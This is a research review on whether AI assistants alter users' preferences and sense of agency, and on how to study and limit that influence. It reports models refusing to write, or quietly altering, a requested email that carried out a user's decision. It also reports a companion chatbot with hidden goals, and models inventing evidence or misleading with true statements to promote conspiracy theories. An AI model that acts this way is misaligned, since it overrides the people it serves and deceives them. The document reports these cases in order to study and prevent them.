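The people who felt the largest gains tended to have unpredictable lives and little support. One was the American with the abusive manager, who was juggling several jobs and had recently lost a parent. She said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". In the Claude conversations, signs of vulnerability were associated with a higher risk of distortion. The two studies examined different people with different methods, but they suggest that the people who feel AI has helped them most may often be those it could most easily mislead.

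### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists usually use "sense of agency" to mean the experience of controlling an action and its effects, which is narrower than the feeling of being able to shape one's life. They measure it in two ways. The simpler is to ask people afterwards how far they caused something, which gives their *judgement* of agency. The other tries to capture the *feeling* of agency that people have without reflecting on it.

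Researchers usually measure the sense of agency through intentional binding. When a person deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the two seem closer together in time than they were. Researchers can ask her to estimate the gap. If she says 450 milliseconds when it was 500, her error is −50. They treat consistently negative errors as a sign that she felt she had caused the tone.

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both measures on people who gave a computer instructions. Fifty people played a game in which they pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. They chose the direction with an arrow key in some rounds, while in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

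The gap between the key press and the voice seemed short to participants, but the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement did not, whether or not they had chosen the direction. However, they said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when they hadn't. So people may feel little agency over what a computer does for them and still conclude, when asked, that they were responsible.

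The evidence that they felt no agency over the ghost's movement is weaker than it looks. The researchers adjusted each error for the true length of the gap. Errors adjusted this way normally average about zero across an experiment, so if people seem to underestimate one gap, they tend to seem to overestimate the other. The result shows that binding was weaker for the ghost's movement than for the voice, but it doesn't clearly show that there was no binding. The computer also followed a simple script, and moving a ghost is very different from asking a language model to write to one's manager.

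A more basic doubt about intentional binding is that it may measure a belief that one event caused another, rather than a feeling of having acted. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes experiments in which binding also occurred when a machine caused the event, and others in which it was no weaker when something else moved the person's body.

Even a perfect measure of this kind would not answer the nurse's question. She knows that if she resigns, she will have caused her own departure, but she doesn't know whether the decision came from her. Toida illustrates the difference with forcing, a technique magicians use to steer a spectator to a particular card. The spectator takes the card with her own hand and feels that she picked it freely. She did move her hand, but she is wrong about how she came to choose that card. *AI-Mediated Self*, a 2026 review of 102 papers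 on AI and people's sense of self, also separates the two, listing agency and authorship under different kinds of risk.

### Losing control without feeling it

An AI system can do something similar when it carries out a decision. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 360 people imagined that they had put $10,000 into a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Then the main investor pulled out. The participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

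When 60 participants asked the assistant for a letter cancelling an investment, it wrote one, and 53 of them sent it. Another 60 asked for the same thing but received a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change. Although they could see the whole letter and ask for corrections, 45 of them sent the wrong letter, and only seven sent one that cancelled the investment.

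They didn't feel that anyone had interfered. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57, compared with 2.52 among people who had received the right letter. The two groups also gave similar ratings for how much it had tried to change their minds, and their confidence in their decisions didn't detectably differ. Like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, those given a substitute letter accepted it as their own.

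Everybody gave the same instruction, but the share who sent a letter that carried it out fell from 88% in the group with the right letter to 12% in the group with the wrong one. This comparison is better evidence that people acted against their own wishes than what they said afterwards. Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 11 said they still wanted to cancel, but many people in this experiment had unsettled wishes. In the group with the right letter, 26 of the 60 said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment, and at least 19 of those had just sent a letter cancelling it.

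The assistant followed a script, but real models can do the same. Yang had six models from 2026 spend ten turns helping a simulated founder plan to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models did this properly in only nine of 90 responses. In 45, they withheld or refused to write the email, and in the other 36 they wrote one that announced a pause or delay. The study used one invented case, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

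The nurse could lose control in this way without any change in what she wants. If she spent a year telling the assistant that she wanted to leave, then asked it to draft a message telling her manager that she was staying, it might write that she was staying "for now". She might send the message without noticing those words, and her manager might start looking for a replacement.

### Feeling manipulated without having been

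The opposite error is to feel manipulated when there was no manipulation, or much less than one thinks. People might make this error more often as they learn how AI systems work. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults talked to it over about a month. They knew it was an AI, but not that it had a hidden strategy. One version of Day kept exploring whatever subject came up, while the other acted "bored" and moved on. Most participants talked to both.

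The researchers then showed participants in three stages how Day worked. Participants first reread their own conversations and picked out moments that interested them. Next, they saw extracts from other people's conversations, and some began to notice that what they had taken for personal attention was a habit of Day's. Finally, they saw Day's psychological profile of them, its stored memories, its advice to itself on how to talk to them, and its goals for the next conversation.

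Before the last stage, half the participants had already said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Afterwards, all 22 saw their conversations differently, though not in the same way. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another participant said that you don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Several discovered that they had overestimated their own influence. One had thought Day had learned not to pry, but that version never pried with anyone. A few laughed at themselves for changing how they talked to try to influence it. Yet 16 still gave Day credit for responding to them, and people kept saying that it "wanted" or "decided" things.

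The woman who called Day a mastermind was partly right, because it had hidden goals and controlled much of the conversation. But its goals were mostly to get her to talk about herself. The researchers didn't measure whether Day had changed what anyone wanted, so we can't conclude that its hidden strategy worked.

Yun and colleagues had no comparison group, and their participants were mostly students and young professionals who knew they were in a study. The interviews are good evidence of the ways people can react to such a discovery, but not of how common each reaction would be.

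When AI influence is widespread, some people will have lost control and feel fine, while others will feel manipulated into preferences that no AI system has influenced. A general warning about AI will reach both groups, but people won't be able to tell from it which group they are in.

### What general suspicion could cost

If people distrusted everything they wanted after using an AI system, most of them might be doubting preferences they would have had anyway. For example, after eight weeks with the covert chatbot, about two in every 100 people who held the view it promoted would be right to distrust that view, and the other 98 would worry needlessly. After an openly persuasive conversation, distrust would be right more often, but still less than half the time.

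A needless worry does little harm if a quick check settles it, but more if people can't make up their minds. One participant in the study of Day said he would rather not know how it worked, because he would always be "looking for, like, hooks". He was describing how he expected to feel, and only about enjoying a conversation. A person who looked for hooks in all her own wishes might find it hard to act on any of them.

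Some indirect evidence suggests that reopening a decision stops people from acting. In Yang's experiment, other participants had an assistant that openly questioned their decision to cancel, or asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Between 47% and 61% of them sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant simply wrote it. But they had to repeat their instruction to get a draft, and the extra step may have made some give up. They were also responding to doubts raised by an assistant rather than to their own suspicions. And some of the delay may have been wise, since many people whose assistant simply wrote the letter changed their minds soon afterwards.

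Suspicion could also make it easier to disown a choice. If everyone believes that AI systems can plant desires, then anyone who does something cruel or foolish can say that the AI made them want to, though this excuse would fail on Frankfurt's view. Some Claude users did make similar complaints about messages they regretted, such as "you made me do stupid things". They may have been partly right. But they were reacting to a particular message that had gone wrong, so their remarks don't show that a general distrust of AI leads people to avoid responsibility.

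The game with the ghost suggests a more ordinary way that people come to feel less responsible. People judged that they had caused the outcome when they had given a specific instruction, and mostly denied it when they had left the choice to the computer. If that carries over to more serious matters, the nurse would feel more responsible for a message when she told the assistant what to say than when she told it to sort things out with her manager. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to reflect on what they have caused, because the immediate feeling can't be relied on to prompt that reflection.

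People who no longer trust their own wishes might even start asking an AI system what they want. It is always available, and it may have a fuller record of their past year than they do. Sharma and colleagues describe heavily dependent users who already ask AI about very small choices, such as "should I shower or eat first", and some who said they couldn't make a decision and just cried. Lila's trouble with her emails was a milder case of trusting the AI's judgment over her own.

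These people doubted themselves, but there is no sign that they did so because they suspected AI of influencing them. They seem to have trusted it too much. The studies also don't show whether self-doubt led them to rely on AI or relying on it made the self-doubt worse, though Lila said her self-doubt came first. So the idea that suspicion of AI would drive people to consult it about their own desires remains a guess, though not an absurd one, because someone who distrusts a wish may still not know what to want instead.

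If the nurse did ask the assistant whether she really wanted to leave, its answer could be very convincing. Day's profile of one participant described her empathy, her anxiety about her career and the coffee she drank every day without liking it. A profile of the nurse might be just as detailed, and she might recognise herself in every line. But it would be based on a year of conversations in which she mostly talked about her job when she was tired.

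## How can lasting changes in preferences be studied?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, and few of them measured what people want for their own lives. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a "preference science" whose experiments would have preference as their main outcome. They defined a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. In their framework, people's surroundings and abilities influence their preferences, while behaviour and preference influence each other. For example, a nurse might write a CV only because an AI assistant offered to help, and then start to want a new job because she has a CV.

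Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of the call in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who said they would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers randomly assigned the topics of conversation. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and by 9.5 among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 among those given impersonal topics. The shares choosing AI in these groups were 31.6%, 24.9% and 20.2% at the start, a larger difference than random assignment would usually produce, though the researchers adjusted for this.

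In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, for three weeks. People usually preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one.

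Both studies measured preferences directly, but only preferences about AI, and neither lasted longer than a month. Work on deeper values is at an even earlier stage. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement, but its follow-up included only 47 people and took place after about two weeks. Its authors say studies over months or years are needed.

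### Why preferences are hard to measure

Behaviour can change without preferences changing, and vice versa. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid one group of ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks and another for a day. Two weeks after the experiment, the first group reported using AI less than the second, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. The first group may have wanted to use AI less but not managed to, or may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. With records from only 326 people, the study could also have missed a real difference.

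Researchers can't just watch what people do and ignore what they say. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. If the nurse stays on the ward, she may love the work, or she may want to leave but keep putting it off. A good study would therefore ask her what she wants and also offer her small choices that require a real sacrifice, such as whether to give up a day off to shadow a school nurse.

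Asking about a preference can also change it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, and that the wording and order of the questions affect the result. Choosing something can also make people like it more afterwards, especially if they had no strong preference before. A nurse who has never thought about leaving may begin to when a researcher asks her about it every month. Repeated questions could also make her view harder to change, if she gets used to giving the same answer. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues asked everyone about the policy every week. This treated all the groups alike, but it may have made people's views harder to change than in ordinary life. Researchers could check for this by questioning some randomly chosen participants only at the end.

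The last problem is that researchers can't observe how any one nurse's preferences would have developed without the assistant. Random assignment can provide that baseline only for a group.

### What different designs can show

| Design | What researchers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to assistants that behave differently | Whether the difference in behaviour changes preferences | What having any assistant does, unless some people go without one |
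| Paid breaks from AI | What happens when willing users stop | What earlier use did, if the effect outlasts the break |
| Staggered product launches | How a product affects a whole population at first | Its long-term effects, once everyone has it |
| Long-running panels | How preferences develop over years | Whether AI caused the changes |
| Goals recorded in advance | Whether people accept how their goals have changed | What caused the change |
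| Simulated users | What would follow if people changed in a certain way | Whether real people do change that way |

Randomly assigning people to different assistants is the best way to find out whether a particular behaviour, such as flattery, changes what people want. But if every group uses an assistant, researchers can't detect effects that all the assistants share. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for five days. Some had an AI that remembered earlier conversations, some had one that knew their answers to a survey, and the rest had one with no personal information. Several attitudes changed over the five days in much the same way whichever version people used. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure to the AI, but because the study had no group without an AI, answering the same questions every day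 could also have contributed.

These experiments also need long follow-ups. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a test lasting about a week, in which the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up. Compared with a balanced version, this moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A study that stopped at three weeks would have made the change look much more durable than it was.

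Paying people to take a break from AI lets researchers study those who already rely on it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks later. But all 625 participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people who depend on it most may have refused. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), probably because they would earn only $5.71 for complying, instead of $80. The researchers adjusted for the difference in dropout and got similar results.

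A break is less useful for finding out what a year of conversations has done. If the nurse stopped using her assistant for two weeks and still wanted to leave, the assistant might not have influenced her wish at all, or it might have changed her mind permanently.

Product launches can provide comparisons that no researcher could afford to set up. Suppose a company gives its assistant a long-term memory in some countries in spring and in others in autumn. Researchers could compare how preferences change over the summer, if they can assume that preferences in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption is much safer if the company chooses the order at random. Even then, the comparison would last only a few months, while people may still be excited about the new feature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns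 that such excitement can fade after a short study ends.

Panels follow the same people for much longer. For example, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) examines how people's motives for using AI relate to problematic use a year later. But people who use AI differently also differ in other ways. The 28-day ChatGPT trial shows why this matters. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that in another paper on that trial, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse. They may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

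The same caution applies to Shi and colleagues' finding that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if it had often validated their feelings. The validation may have led them to prefer AI, but people who were already starting to prefer it may also have told it more about their feelings, giving it more to validate.

A different question is whether a person's preferences have changed in a way she accepts, and recording her goals in advance would help answer it. At the start, each nurse would write down what she wants, why, and what kinds of reasons or experiences should change her mind. The researchers would keep the only copy. Two years later she would describe her goals again before seeing what she wrote, because people can mistake a false record of their views for a real one. She would then say whether she accepts the change, and someone who didn't know which assistant she had used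 would check the change against the conditions she wrote down at the start. This second check is useful because her new preferences will affect her judgment. But she may have been wrong at the start about what should change her mind.

Studies with simulated users cost little and harm nobody. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) add in *Long-term Measurements* that simulations can explore harms that haven't happened yet, but they warn that simulated people become unrealistic over long periods and can turn into stereotypes. A simulation of how the nurse changes over two years also needs a theory of how preferences change, which is what researchers are trying to discover. So simulations are better for planning a study than for answering that question. For example, researchers can check whether their planned analysis would find an effect that programmers had built into the simulation.

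### How many people would a study need?

Small effects need very large studies. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (called 80% power) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.034, which Velez and colleagues found for covert persuasion, n is about 13,600. In the personalisation study, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30 or more. Detecting an effect about one-ninth as large takes roughly 78 times as many people, because d is squared.

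Measuring preferences beforehand makes the task much easier. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from differences that existed before the study, and researchers can subtract much of it if they know where each person started. If the earlier measurement has a correlation of r with the final one, the number needed falls to

n × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, a study needs 13,600 × 0.19, or about 2,600 people per group. Velez and colleagues had measured each person's views on basic income six times before, and the precision of their results suggests a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.9. Even so, a study like theirs, with 2,566 people in total, would detect an effect of 0.034 slightly less than half the time by this standard.

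A correlation of 0.9 is plausible over a few months but probably not over two years, since people change for many reasons. If it fell to 0.6, the study would need about 8,700 people per group. It would also have to allow for dropouts. Velez and colleagues lost 19% of their participants in eight weeks, even though they paid them. If half the participants dropped out over two years, researchers would have to start with about 17,400 per group.

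An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that about 3% of people changed by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed. The second possibility is more worrying, but researchers can't detect it from the average alone. To detect it, they would have to decide in advance which people are most likely to be affected, such as nurses who live alone, and recruit enough of them to study separately.

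### The comparison group is disappearing

All these calculations assume that the assistant affects only the people who use it. But if it persuades a nurse that nursing is a dead end, she may repeat its arguments to her colleagues, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose that using an AI assistant makes 10 more nurses in every 100 want to leave their jobs, and that listening to these nurses makes 4 more in every 100 of their colleagues who don't use one want to leave too. A study that compares the two groups would find an effect of 6 per 100. If the idea spread until the colleagues had also changed by 10 per 100, the study would find no effect, even though the assistant had influenced both groups.

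*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a similar problem with experiments that pay people to quit social media. Someone who quits alone still has friends who use it and may pick up their habits, so quitting alone may have a much smaller effect than if everyone quit. One partial solution is to randomise whole groups of people who know one another. For nurses, that could mean giving everyone on a ward the same assistant. But this wouldn't capture changes in the profession as a whole, such as hospitals raising pay because so many nurses want to leave.

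Researchers can sometimes test for interference. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied patients with access to a chatbot. Among patients without access, it found no significant differences between those whose doctors also saw chatbot users and those whose doctors didn't. This suggests that the chatbot's effects didn't spread between patients through shared doctors. But the doctors may have talked to each other, which would have made the two groups more alike. Influence can also spread through the AI. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) notes that if an AI learns from its conversations, what one participant says can affect what the AI tells the next.

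AI may affect even people who never use it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that some words AI systems overuse are becoming more common in unscripted spoken English. This may mean AI is changing how people talk, though its authors accept that the words may have been spreading already and that AI may only have sped this up.

Finding people who will go without AI is getting harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by having them do some tasks without it (METR, 2026). Some refused to take part, although the study paid $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that its results were unreliable and probably underestimated the benefit, because the study was missing the people and tasks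 that AI helps most.

A study of preferences could have the same problem, because the nurses whom an assistant has influenced most may be the least willing to give it up. This is a strong reason to collect baseline data now, especially from people who haven't started using AI or who use it only for work. Even if researchers can run a better experiment in 2030, they won't be able to go back and ask what people wanted in 2026. Early data won't replace a comparison group, since preferences would have changed anyway, but measuring preferences several times before people start using AI would show how fast they were already changing.

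### Consent, debriefing and company data

Researchers studying covert influence can't tell participants exactly what they will try to change, because participants would watch for it. Researchers usually warn them in general terms, as Velez and colleagues did, and explain the rest later. In their manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video and a written explanation, then checked their understanding with a compulsory quiz. The personalisation study debriefed even those who dropped out and let everyone ask for their data to be deleted.

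This works well for a conversation about an imaginary investment, but much less well for a change in what someone wants from life. Deleting the nurse's data wouldn't undo her resignation, and an explanation may not restore her old preference. The DeepMind team thought it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, so it studied only low-level harm. That was right, but it means we are least likely to have experimental evidence about the most serious changes.

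Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reducing an influence that already exists. If an ordinary assistant flatters its users, an experiment could give half of them a less flattering version. The comparison would show what the flattery does without exposing anyone to more of it than usual. Researchers would still need to monitor the less flattering version, because it could also do harm, for instance by seeming cold to someone in distress. In a two-day pilot for the personalisation study, the team found that the AI was heightening the emotion in some conversations, and changed its instructions before the main study.

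In a study lasting years, consenting once at the start isn't enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", in which participants can reconsider as the study goes on. But the assistant may have changed their willingness to continue. Researchers could therefore also ask participants at the start what would make them want to stop, and remind them of their answers later.

Companies have the data and can change their products for millions of people overnight. Franklin and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for company researchers, provided they follow ethical and legal rules for behavioural experiments even when the purpose is commercial. Outside researchers rely on companies' cooperation, as Shi and colleagues relied on OpenAI's, or on users who donate their conversations. Donors may not be typical users, since people are probably less willing to share embarrassing conversations.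 Companies may also prefer not to publish results that make their products look bad. Outside researchers could guard against this by agreeing with the company beforehand that they will register the analysis and publish whatever they find.

### A two-year study of nurses

A study could recruit nurses who already talk to an AI assistant about work. Half of the wards would keep the ordinary assistant. On the other half, the assistant would have an extra instruction to ask what is good about a nurse's job as well as what is bad when she talks about it, and not to take sides on whether she should leave. The study would randomise this instruction rather than the underlying model, because the company will probably replace the model several times in two years. A third group with no assistant would be valuable, but METR's experience suggests that few nurses would stay in it.

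Before the study starts, the researchers measure each nurse's preferences several times over three months and record her goals. They then track:

- how much she wants to leave, and whether she will give up a day off to try another job
- whether she actually leaves, according to staff records that she has agreed to share
- whether any change in her goals fits the conditions she set at the start
- how good or bad her situation is, judged from staffing levels and health checks rather than from what she says
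- whether she is glad of her decision a year after making it

The fourth measurement matters most because it would help separate good influence from bad. It would show whether the ordinary assistant mostly persuades nurses whose health is suffering, or persuades nurses on well-run wards just as often.

Detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations would be very expensive, so the researchers might aim to detect 0.1 instead, which would move a nurse from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If the early and final measurements have a correlation of 0.6, that takes about 1,000 nurses per group. But nurses on the same ward tend to have similar views, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 from different wards. If that similarity is modest (a correlation of 0.05), the study needs about 2,000 nurses per group, and if half drop out, it needs to start with about 4,000.

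A study that is too small will usually find no significant difference even if one exists, so that result alone wouldn't count against the worry. With about 2,000 nurses finishing in each group, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07, which would rule out an average effect of 0.1 in either direction. This would be strong evidence against the worry if the nurses who left while using the ordinary assistant also had reasons just as good as those of the nurses who left while using the other one, and were just as glad a year later. Even then, both versions might have changed the nurses in the same way. To check for that, the researchers would need to know how nurses' preferences were changing before they had assistants, which they can learn only from data collected at the time.

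## How could AI influence on preferences be limited?

A two-year study of nurses that started today wouldn't have results before 2029, but developers have to decide now how their assistants should behave. They could start by asking users which changes in themselves they would welcome.

### Asking before changing someone

Ashton and Franklin think an ideal recommender system would respect people's preferences about how their preferences change, including what causes the change. They suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask permission before showing it. Film ratings work a little like this, because they let viewers avoid a film based on its contents, though they don't predict its effect on the viewer. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it wrongly infers that a man loves 1970s musicals, he can correct it, and it can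 treat the ones he watched as an anomaly.

A system can only ask permission for changes it can predict. In the MIT and Carnegie Mellon test of manipulation detectors, even with access to the whole conversation, the best language models explained less than a fifth of the variation in how far people's beliefs moved. Asking can also influence people. A message warning the nurse that tonight's conversation might make her want to leave nursing could give her the idea. And since each conversation would change her very little, she would probably agree every time. It would be more practical to let her set a standing rule, such as that the assistant shouldn't take sides about her job.

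Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system that needs people's permission could also gain by changing what they permit, though nobody knows how easy that would be. They cite work suggesting that higher-order preferences are relatively stable. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. But a year of conversations with an assistant might change even stable preferences, and a person who relaxes a rule one night may be doing so because of what the assistant has said. Designers could let users tighten their rules immediately but make them wait a week to loosen them.

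### A cap on influence

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran also start from higher-order preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, they use them to rule out certain policies, whatever score those policies would earn. One of their constraints, "bounded influence", limits how far a system may move someone from a baseline. They measure the gap at each step t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The distance measure, d, depends on how the system represents preferences. It could be the difference between two scores or, if the system uses the probabilities that a person will choose various options, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

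A policy must then satisfy two limits:

- Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Suppose, as an invented example, that the nurse scores her wish to leave from 0 to 100 each month. Her score would rise slowly even without an assistant. The gap between her scores with and without the assistant must never exceed 8 points (δ_max), and the monthly gaps must total no more than 20 (B).

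| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Largest gap | Total of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant (baseline) | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | | |
| Gradual influence | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 | 8 | 20 |
| Early influence that lasts | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Sudden influence | 20 | 22 | 24 | 36 | 10 | 10 |

Only the gradual influence stays within both limits, although by month 4 it has moved her further than the early influence has. The early influence breaks the limit on the total because a lasting change counts again every month. Even a one-point change would use up that limit in 20 months if it lasted, so the limit makes little sense unless designers also choose the period it covers.

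Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written, it limits distance. A system that moved the nurse 8 points on the first evening would comply. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

The formula can also hide large effects. In principle it applies to one person, but in practice developers would have to compare group averages. If an assistant made half of all nurses 20 points keener to leave and the other half 20 points less keen, the average gap would be zero.

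### Who picks the baseline?

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open. They suggest that it could sometimes be a system that does very little, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. This choice can matter more than the size of the cap. Suppose a company uses last year's assistant as the baseline, and that assistant had the gradual influence in the table. A new version could raise the nurse's scores to 24, 30, 36 and 42 and still comply, because each is only 2 to 8 points above last year's. By month 4 she would be 16 points keener to leave than with no assistant, which is twice the permitted gap, and the company could then use this version as the baseline for the next one.

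A company shouldn't choose its own baseline, or change it with every release. A regulator could fix one, but it would need data on people who don't use the system, and these people are getting harder to find.

A cap also blocks good changes. If the assistant showed the nurse sound evidence that night shifts were damaging her heart, her preference might shift 30 points in an evening, which the cap would forbid. Kanwal and Tran accept that how people would have been without the system is an inadequate baseline when their existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. The cap does work in both directions, so it would also stop an assistant from keeping someone's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed a great deal.

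Designers could exempt preference changes from a numerical cap if they come from evidence the user can check. But designers would then have to decide what counts as evidence, and a cap is attractive mainly because it avoids such decisions. A cap seems most useful as an alarm, which means someone should investigate when an assistant moves people's preferences unusually far from a fixed baseline.

Kanwal and Tran propose four other constraints. One that suits the nurse's case particularly well is that a system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. An assistant that followed this rule might suggest unpaid leave or fewer shifts before it helped the nurse write a resignation letter. Another constraint is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. This has the same weakness as scoring everything by a person's final preferences, because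 the system may have changed the preferences people judge by. Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion that remembers years of conversations would face stricter rules than a spelling checker.

### Would it be enough to make AI accurate?

*Constructive Alignment* also requires that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that people's preferences depend on. Developers can test this more easily than a cap on influence, because they can check beliefs against facts.

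*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then discussed it with an AI system told to argue for or against it, and rated it again. The researchers let the AI invent evidence in three of the experiments and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other.

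| AI system | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these systems could generally push people towards a conspiracy theory about as well as away from one. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference. Telling the AI to be accurate cut its effect in pushing people towards the theories by roughly two-thirds and left it about as good at arguing against them.

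In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other three models. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. So developers can build this resistance into a model, but most leading developers hadn't done so at the time.

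Corrections worked too. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it might have misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o corrected the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before participants talked to the AI. One participant was 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after they talked to the AI and fell to 10% after the correction.

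This is encouraging, but the corrections came within minutes, before people had repeated the theory to friends or acted on it. Users also seldom get corrections like these, written by someone who had the full transcript and knew that the AI had been trying to mislead.

### Misleading people with true statements

The accuracy instruction worked partly by making GPT-4o change sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it was 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction. Costello and colleagues didn't register this experiment separately and describe its results as exploratory, but the difference is large.

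They think the AI was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find little to correct.

An accuracy rule is even weaker when the subject is what someone wants. The assistant could accurately tell the nurse how many nurses burn out, how many patients assault staff and how much more she could earn elsewhere, and never mention that nurses who change wards are often happier. It could also ask about her worst shift every evening without making any claims. Costello and colleagues could compare the AI's conclusion with the evidence, and they classified 91% of the theories in their first three experiments as false, but "I want to leave nursing" isn't true or false in that way.

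A stricter rule would cover what the assistant leaves out. It could require the assistant to mention the most important facts on each side when a user is weighing a major decision, including any that count against what she seems to want. Developers would have to decide which facts are important, and an assistant that balanced everything would be tiresome. But they could test this rule by giving the assistant the same facts about a ward in two conversations, one with a happy nurse and one with a miserable nurse. They would then check whether it mentions the same advantages and drawbacks to both.

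A model may fail to apply even a good rule in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to promote conspiracy theories might still give a one-sided picture of someone's marriage or job, so developers need to test it in those conversations too.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The European Commission, in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, divides the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

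- Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

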